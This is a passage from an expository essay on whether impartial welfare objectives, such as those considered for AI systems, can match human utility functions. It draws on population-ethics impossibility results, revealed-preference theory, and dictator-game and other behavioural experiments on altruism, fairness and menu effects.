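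Leaving one comparison undecided is not enough. If the system were undecided about whether a thousand people at 100 are better than the huge population at 3, but accepted the other three conditions, transitivity would still make it prefer the huge population. Eckersley proves that at least two of the conditions in any such cycle must be uncertain.

One reply is that an undecided ranking does not satisfy the four conditions either. It contradicts none of them, but it fails to make the judgement that at least two of them require. The system also has to respond somehow when it faces the choice, and even doing nothing may determine which people exist. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and concedes that none is ideal.

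Another reply rejects one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree so widely about it. This is a good reason for caution about decisions that affect who will exist, but a weaker one elsewhere. If a hospital is choosing which of its current patients to treat first, and the choice does not affect who is born, the quality and dominance addition conditions do not apply. The hospital can then use any member of the additive family without contradiction, though it still has to choose α.

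## Can such an objective match a human utility function?

People weigh their own interests against others', so we can ask whether any of these objectives describes how somebody chooses. The answer depends on which choices we look at. Two objectives are behaviourally equivalent relative to a set of choice problems if they select the same options in every problem in the set.

If the earlier options A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (2, 9) and D (0, 10) are payoffs with the agent's first, an egoist and an altruist who maximises own payoff + ½ × other's payoff both choose A. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent relative to that one menu. They are not equivalent if the set of menus also includes the choice between A and (9, 3), because only the altruist gives up 1 so that the other person gains 3. If the set includes every pair of options, two objectives are equivalent only if they rank all the options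 the same way. If it also includes every lottery, and both objectives obey expected utility theory, equivalence requires their utility functions to be positive affine transformations of each other.

An objective could therefore match a human utility function in a weak sense, if it is the utility function of a possible person. It could also match the utility functions of some actual people, or of everybody. Almost all the objectives in the earlier sections match the utility function of a possible person, some roughly match those of actual people, and none matches everybody's.

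### Which objectives a possible person could have

Gérard Debreu showed that lexicographic rankings of the plane have no utility function. He also proved in 1954 that continuity removes this problem, so any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of payoffs or welfare levels has a continuous utility function.

If the ranking also satisfies strong Pareto, the proof is short. For each outcome, we find the equal distribution (t, t) that is as good as the outcome, and use t as the outcome's utility. Some equal distributions are at least as good as the outcome and others are no better, so continuity guarantees that at least one ties with it, and strong Pareto guarantees that only one does. For an agent who maximises own payoff + 3 × other's payoff, this gives A, B, C and D utilities of 2.5, 4, 7.25 and 7.5.

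This construction works no matter whose payoff counts for more. An agent who cares a thousand times as much about strangers as about herself has a utility function, just as an egoist does. Someone who resents other people's gains violates strong Pareto, but Debreu's general theorem still applies to her. Among the objectives we have considered, the main ones that no utility function can represent are those that give strict priority to one thing over another when welfare can vary continuously, though a person could still follow such a rule.

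In practice we observe only a limited number of choices, never a complete ranking. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that gives the conditions under which a utility function can explain such choices. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) applies the theorem to a person who repeatedly divides money between herself and somebody else, at different prices of giving. If she chooses x when she could have afforded y, she reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, that she likes x at least as much as y, she never chooses y when she could have had x with money left over.

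By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices from straight budget lines satisfies GARP if and only if some non-satiated utility function explains the choices. Non-satiation is required because a function that gave every outcome the same number would explain any choices. If a non-satiated function explains the choices, so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave.

For example, suppose a woman has 40 tokens to divide. In the first problem, each token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she passes it on. She passes 35, so she gets 15 points and the other person gets 35. In the second problem, the values are reversed, and she passes only 5, so she gets 35 points and the other person gets 15. She could have reached each outcome in the other problem with about 27 of her 40 tokens, then used the rest to give both people more points. A utility function that increases with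 both people's points can't explain her choices, because it would have to rank each outcome above the other.

Choices that satisfy GARP may not identify the agent's objective. An agent who maximises only the other person's payoff gives everything away, however many points that takes. So does an agent who puts the other person's payoff strictly first and uses their own only to break ties. An agent who maximises own payoff + 5 × other's payoff also gives everything away if giving the other person one point never takes more than 4 of their own. All three agents make the same choices from these budgets, although the tie-breaking agent has no utility function over all possible payoffs.

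Altruism alone does not prevent a ranking from having a utility function, so a claim that no human utility function could match an altruistic objective needs a premise about human beings, such as that everybody favours themselves.

### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen warned against concluding that a person who maximises a utility function is promoting her own welfare. If we define people's interests as whatever their choices maximise, then an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all pursue their own interests, however well or badly their lives go.

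Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. Sympathy means that another person's welfare affects one's own. Commitment means choosing something despite expecting an available alternative to be better for oneself. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. Sen considered sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person benefits when she helps.

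Suppose two people always choose the option with the highest total payoff. The first is sympathetic, and her welfare equals that total. The second acts from commitment, and her welfare equals her own payoff. When both choose C over A, the first person's welfare rises from 10 to 11 and the second's falls from 10 to 2. They make the same choices among payoffs in every menu, so one utility function represents both people's preferences, but it measures welfare only for the first.

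Other choices might tell them apart. A sympathetic person could also avoid distress by never hearing about the torture, but not hearing about it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the torture to stop. To use such choices, we would have to include what people know in the description of each outcome, and the theorems about payoffs and welfare levels leave that out. Without such choices, an objective can match everything a person does and still be a poor guide to what is good for her.

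### Impartial objectives and people who favour themselves

An objective that satisfies anonymity ranks A and D equally, but a person who favours herself prefers A. If both rankings are continuous and satisfy strong Pareto, they also differ on nearby pairs. For example, the objective ranks (0, 10.1) above A, but the person still prefers A if she favours herself enough to outweigh the small increase over D.

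An agent who maximises her own payoff plus half the other person's refuses to give up 1 unit when the other person would gain more than 1 but less than 2, even though giving it up would increase the plain sum of their payoffs. If the other person would gain less than 1 or more than 2, she makes the same choice as a utilitarian.

Someone who favours herself can also match an impartial objective when her own payoff is not at stake. If she puts a weight of ½ on each of two strangers, she divides a grant between them exactly as a utilitarian would. She could therefore be impartial on a hospital's allocation committee and still favour herself at home. Whether her utility function matches the impartial objective depends on the set of choice problems.

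No objective can match the preferences of two people who rank a pair of options in opposite ways. If Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x, any single ranking differs from at least one of theirs, and a ranking that treats x and y as tied differs from both. Two egoists dividing $10 have this conflict.

We could try to avoid this with one formula that refers to "own payoff" and "other's payoff", which can rank outcomes differently for Ann and Bob. "Maximise your own payoff" would describe both egoists. But if we list the chooser's payoff first, and one person prefers (10, 0) to (4, 4) while another prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0), no such formula fits both. Experiments show that people differ in this way.

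### Andreoni and Miller's dictator games

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether a utility function could explain people's generosity. They had 176 economics students make a series of decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous student. Students in four of the sessions made eight decisions each, and those in the fifth made eleven. A token could be worth a different number of points to each person, so giving the other student one point meant giving up between a quarter of a point and 4 points. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out, paying 10 cents per point.

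Three simple objectives lead to very different choices in this experiment. In the table, the chooser's points come first.

| | Own payoff only | Sum of payoffs | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, worth 3 if kept and 1 if passed | (120, 0) | (120, 0) | (30, 30) |
| 40 tokens, worth 1 if kept and 3 if passed | (40, 0) | (0, 120) | (30, 30) |
| 60 tokens, worth 1 either way | (60, 0) | Any division | (30, 30) |
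| Students who fitted exactly | 22.7% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| Students closest to this objective | 47.2% | 22.4% | 30.4% |

The last row includes the students who fitted exactly. Only 18 of the 176 violated GARP or one of two stricter versions of it, and for most of these a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation of GARP. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious each violation was with Afriat's efficiency score, which is 1 if the choices are consistent and falls the more we have to relax the budgets to remove the contradictions. Only three students scored below 0.95, so for more than 98% of the students, some utility function came close to explaining their choices.

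This would mean little if the test were hard to fail, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78% violated the axioms when they made eight decisions, and 95% did when they made eleven.

They also estimated utility functions for the students who did not exactly fit one of the simple objectives, and used all the results to predict behaviour elsewhere. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, the estimates implied a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%, and the actual rate was 20%.

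The simple labels are more precise than the choices support. Eleven students seemed to maximise the sum of payoffs, because they gave everything when a token was worth more to the other person and nothing when it was worth more to themselves. But when a token was worth the same to both people, six of them kept everything. Any weight between ½ and 1 on the other person's payoff would lead to all of these six students' choices. Another student gave everything away when the values were equal, which fits a weight between 1 and 2. Among weighted sums of payoffs, only the remaining four students' choices require equal weights.

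The choices of the 25 students who always equalised payoffs are ambiguous too. These students could be maximising the lower payoff, or they could have Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion. When a student has to give up at most 4 points to give the other person one, anyone with β above 0.8 always chooses equality, as would someone who maximises the lower payoff.

Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 students in the last session a second task that can distinguish between these objectives. The division of tokens was fixed, and students chose how many cents each token was worth, from 0 to 10. In one decision, the student had 20 tokens and the other person had 110. A student who maximised the lower payoff would choose 10 cents. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each extra cent per token changes the student's utility by 20 − 90α, so if α is above 0.22, she would do best by making the tokens worthless.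 Nobody did so, although eight students chose less than 10 cents. Only one student ever chose zero, in a more unequal decision.

These results count against the exact formula but not against envy in general, since eight of the 34 students sometimes gave up money to reduce someone else's payoff. Andreoni and Miller found that four of the eight made choices that fit convex preferences. The result also suggests that people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game may be reacting to how the proposer treated them as well as to the inequality. If so, we would need to know what the other person did before we could write down the utility function, as with Segal and Sobel's reciprocal players.

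### Larger tests of consistency

At Berkeley, Fisman and colleagues ran a test that was much harder to pass, in which 76 students each made 50 choices by clicking on a graph of possible divisions. Only eight students never violated GARP, and all eight always kept everything for themselves. So for each student who gave anything, no well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs exactly explained all 50 choices.

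Most students came fairly close, however. Of the 76, 54 had efficiency scores above 0.90, and 41 had scores above 0.95. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.60. In the same simulation, random choosers averaged 0.91 when they faced only eight randomly drawn budgets, which is why Andreoni and Miller's threshold is less demanding than it looks.

Few students had one of the simple objectives. Twenty were selfish, two maximised the sum and two came close to maximising the lower payoff. To describe other people, the researchers estimated the formula

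[a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on oneself and ρ describes the trade-off between equality and the total. If ρ is 1, the person maximises a weighted sum, and as ρ falls she cares more about equality. With a = ½, this is the power family from the previous section, applied to payoffs instead of welfare, and its aversion to inequality is 1 − ρ. Of the 45 students for whom they estimated the formula, 22 had ρ between 0.1 and 0.9 and so leaned towards a higher total, while 14 leaned clearly towards equality.

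Students at one university may not be typical. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, ran a similar experiment online in which 1,002 American adults each divided money between themselves and an unknown American. They classified 31% of the participants as giving equal weight to both people and 16% as selfish, with the rest in between. About 58% put more emphasis on equality than on the total.

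These figures partly support the idea that an impartial objective can match actual people. Nearly a third of the sample gave a stranger's payoff about as much weight as their own, but they differed in how they traded equality against the total, so they did not share a single objective. Of the 1,002 people, 85 consistently equalised payoffs and only two consistently maximised the sum, which is the objective Maskin's axioms single out if we treat payoffs as a measure of welfare.

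Age, income, education and other observable characteristics explained only about 5% of the variation in the estimated parameters, but the parameters predicted behaviour outside the experiment. People who put more emphasis on the total were less likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, after adjusting for demographics and state of residence. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Yale law students who put more emphasis on the total were more likely to go into corporate law, and those who cared more about equality were more likely to work for non-profit organisations.

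Decision-makers can have different preferences from the people they decide for. According to *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, almost 80% of the Yale law students put the total ahead of equality, compared with just under half of a general-population sample. The law students were also more often selfish. An objective fitted to future judges and officials would tend to misrepresent the public's preferences.

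Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, found that people's preferences in 2013 strongly predicted those in 2016, although people whose household income had risen became more self-interested. A utility function that matches someone today may therefore need different weights if their household income rises.

All these experiments involve small sums, and how people share them may not show how they would share everything they own. Andreoni and Miller point out that the payoffs are changes in consumption, not total consumption. Someone who splits $10 equally with a stranger rarely splits her salary that way. An impartial objective can therefore be behaviourally equivalent to her utility function relative to the laboratory budgets and still differ from it in most of her important decisions.

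### When the menu changes the choice

So far we have assumed that a person has one ranking of payoffs and applies it to every menu. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews evidence against this assumption. In an experiment by John List, dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could give away up to $5, about 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50, which left both people with $7.50. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, while only 20% took the dollar.

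Suppose a dictator would choose (7.5, 7.5) in the first game and (10, 5) in the second. Both outcomes are available in both games, and the second game adds (11, 4). If she had a fixed ranking without ties, the new option could change her choice only if she chose it. She therefore violates the choice-theory version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option she doesn't pick leave her choice unchanged. (Arrow's axiom of the same name concerns social rankings.) List compared groups of people, so we do not see any one person reverse her choice, but Capraro and colleagues conclude that preferences over payoffs alone cannot explain the pattern. One possible explanation is Breitmoser and Vorjohann's reference points, which depend on what the dictator can take.

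Warm glow, the pleasure of giving, could also explain it. Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, argue that giving feels good only if one was free not to give. Let m be the most that the agent could have kept for herself. Under their theory, she values an allocation x in which she receives x₁ at

U(x, m − x₁),

where U never falls when the sacrifice m − x₁ rises.

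For instance, suppose her utility is her own payoff plus twice the square root of her sacrifice. Her best choice is then to sacrifice exactly $1, whatever the most selfish option is. In List's first game, she could keep all $10, so she gives away $1 and the outcome is (9, 6). In the second, she could have $11, so she sacrifices $1 by leaving the recipient's money alone, and the outcome is (10, 5). She does not care about the recipient's payoff, yet no fixed utility function over the two payoffs makes each outcome her only best choice in its game.

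Evren and Minardi recover an agent's utility function from how she ranks menus. The agent in the example values the first game at 9 + 2 = 11, but she values (9, 6) at only 9 if nothing else is available, so she would rather choose it freely than have somebody impose it on her. A pure altruist who chose (9, 6) would be indifferent, because only the final allocation matters to her. Someone who gives out of obligation might prefer a smaller menu that removes the opportunity to give.

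Their theorem characterises this kind of preference. Under its most distinctive axiom, weak instrumentalism, the menu affects the agent only through her most selfish option and the option she chooses. The axioms leave U largely unrestricted, so they again determine a family of objectives rather than a single one.

Whether other people are watching can matter as well. Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, models a person who privately chooses a menu and then publicly chooses from it. If there is one other person and utility equals money, she ranks allocations in private by

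k × own payoff + other's payoff,

and in public by

(1 − p)k × own payoff + (1 + s) × other's payoff.

The parameter k measures selfishness and s measures shame. Positive values of p represent pride in acting altruistically, and negative values represent the temptation to be selfish. With k = 2, p = 0.2 and s = 0.6, the agent puts twice as much weight on herself in private but equal weight on both people in public. She would choose A from the earlier options in private and C in public. An ordinary utility function over payoffs can represent her private ranking or her public ranking, but not both.

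The same numbers can explain why some people leave a dictator game. Suppose the agent can divide $10 publicly or leave with $9 without the recipient finding out about the game. If she keeps all $10 in the game, she values the money at 20 but loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 through shame, which leaves 14. Her public weights are equal, so every other division is also worth 14 to her. Leaving with $9 is worth 18, so she leaves. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which some dictators paid $1 to avoid the game.

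Temptation has the opposite effect. Saito reports an experiment by Jawwad Noor and Linh Ren in which dictators gave away an average of 65% of their money when the payment would arrive a month later, but 38% when it would arrive immediately.

Saito's axioms determine k, p and s uniquely for a given person. This uniqueness comes from a linear structure that makes the person's public choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the model cannot explain a reversal like the one in List's games. Evren and Minardi's model can explain such a reversal, but it leaves more of the utility function undetermined.

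Even with the menu and the audience fixed, wording can affect what people choose. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between an equal division and one with a higher total. People were more likely to choose the equal division if the experimenter labelled it "more fair", and the higher total if the experimenter labelled it "more generous". People also cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". Some researchers found that dictators were more generous when the money initially belonged to the recipient, but others could not replicate this.

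Whether a choice involves lying also matters to people. In one experiment, many people told the truth even though a lie would have earned them more money. They chose differently between the same payoffs when they didn't have to lie.

A defender of utility functions can describe the outcomes in more detail. Keeping $10 after refusing to take a dollar would then be a different outcome from keeping $10 as the most selfish option, just as losing a fair toss was a different outcome in Broome's theory of fairness. With enough detail, a utility function can represent these choices. But it then depends on more than people's payoffs or welfare levels, so none of the formulas that use only those can match it.

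### Chances given to other people

Lotteries create a further difficulty. *Other Regarding Preferences in Environments of Risk* (Borah, 2009) discusses an experiment by Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec in which subjects could keep €20 or give someone else any chance of receiving it instead. About 30% gave the other person some chance, and the average chance they gave was 9%.

Most of them would presumably have kept the money if forced to choose between keeping all of it and giving all of it away. If so, expected utility over final allocations requires them to give the other person no chance of getting it, since any chance replaces a better outcome with a worse one. This is the same problem as in Diamond's kidney example, except that here the decision-maker has a stake in the result.

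Borah proposes that people care about what others could have received as well as what others actually receive. A subject who keeps the €20 may feel better about it if the other person had some chance of winning. This would also help explain why subjects gave the other person a higher chance when separate draws determined the two payoffs, so that both could win. An objective could therefore match someone's choices between sure payoffs but fail to match her choices when she can give other people a chance of a payoff.

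### Choosing as if everyone did the same

People can also act for reasons unrelated to the consequences of their own choice. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) describes a person who picks the action that would lead to the consequences she prefers if everybody else chose it too.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff but reasons in this way cooperates, because 3 is more than 1. She does so even if she knows that her opponent will defect, and receives 0 instead of 1. An observer who assumed that she was choosing for the sake of the actual payoffs would infer that she put a weight of at least 1/3 on her opponent's payoff, though she may not care about it at all. Salonia warns that we can misread people's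 preferences if we infer them from the consequences of their choices, which is close to Sen's point about commitment.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that evolution can favour a mixture of this reasoning and self-interest. In their model, people cannot observe each other's preferences, but those with similar preferences may be more likely to meet. Under certain conditions, the preferences that survive maximise

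(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if the opponent acted the same way,

where κ measures how much more likely similar people are to meet. If people meet completely at random, κ is 0 and self-interest survives.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, such a person cooperates if κ is above 1/3, whatever her opponent does. An altruist who puts a weight of γ on the opponent's payoff cooperates if γ is above 1/3, so the two behave the same way in this game when κ = γ. They can behave differently in a game where both players receive 2 if they both choose left, 1 if they both choose right, and 0 otherwise. If the opponent is going to choose right, the altruist chooses right too. A person with κ above 1/2 chooses left, so both players receive 0. No objective that increases with both players' actual payoffs can match her choice.

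Alger and Weibull's theory lets people differ in how moral they are along one dimension, and predicts that everyone ends up equally moral. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It studies two-player games with two actions, in which people act on their material payoffs plus a moral adjustment. It translates the five "moral foundations" of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) into such adjustments. A principle is stable if people who follow it do at least as well materially as everyone else, even after a small group adopts some other principle.

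Avataneo and colleagues prove that each of these games has at least two stable principles. Fairness, unlike care, is always one of them. People with different moral principles can therefore coexist, so evolution need not produce a single human utility function that an objective could match. The main model assumes that people can observe each other's principles, but the researchers extend the results to imperfect observation.

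Survival is also a weak reason to adopt a principle, because some stable principles do not raise average payoffs above what self-interested players would achieve. A principle can be stable even when it completely outweighs material payoffs, but Avataneo and colleagues prove that in that case it never makes the population better off than self-interest would.
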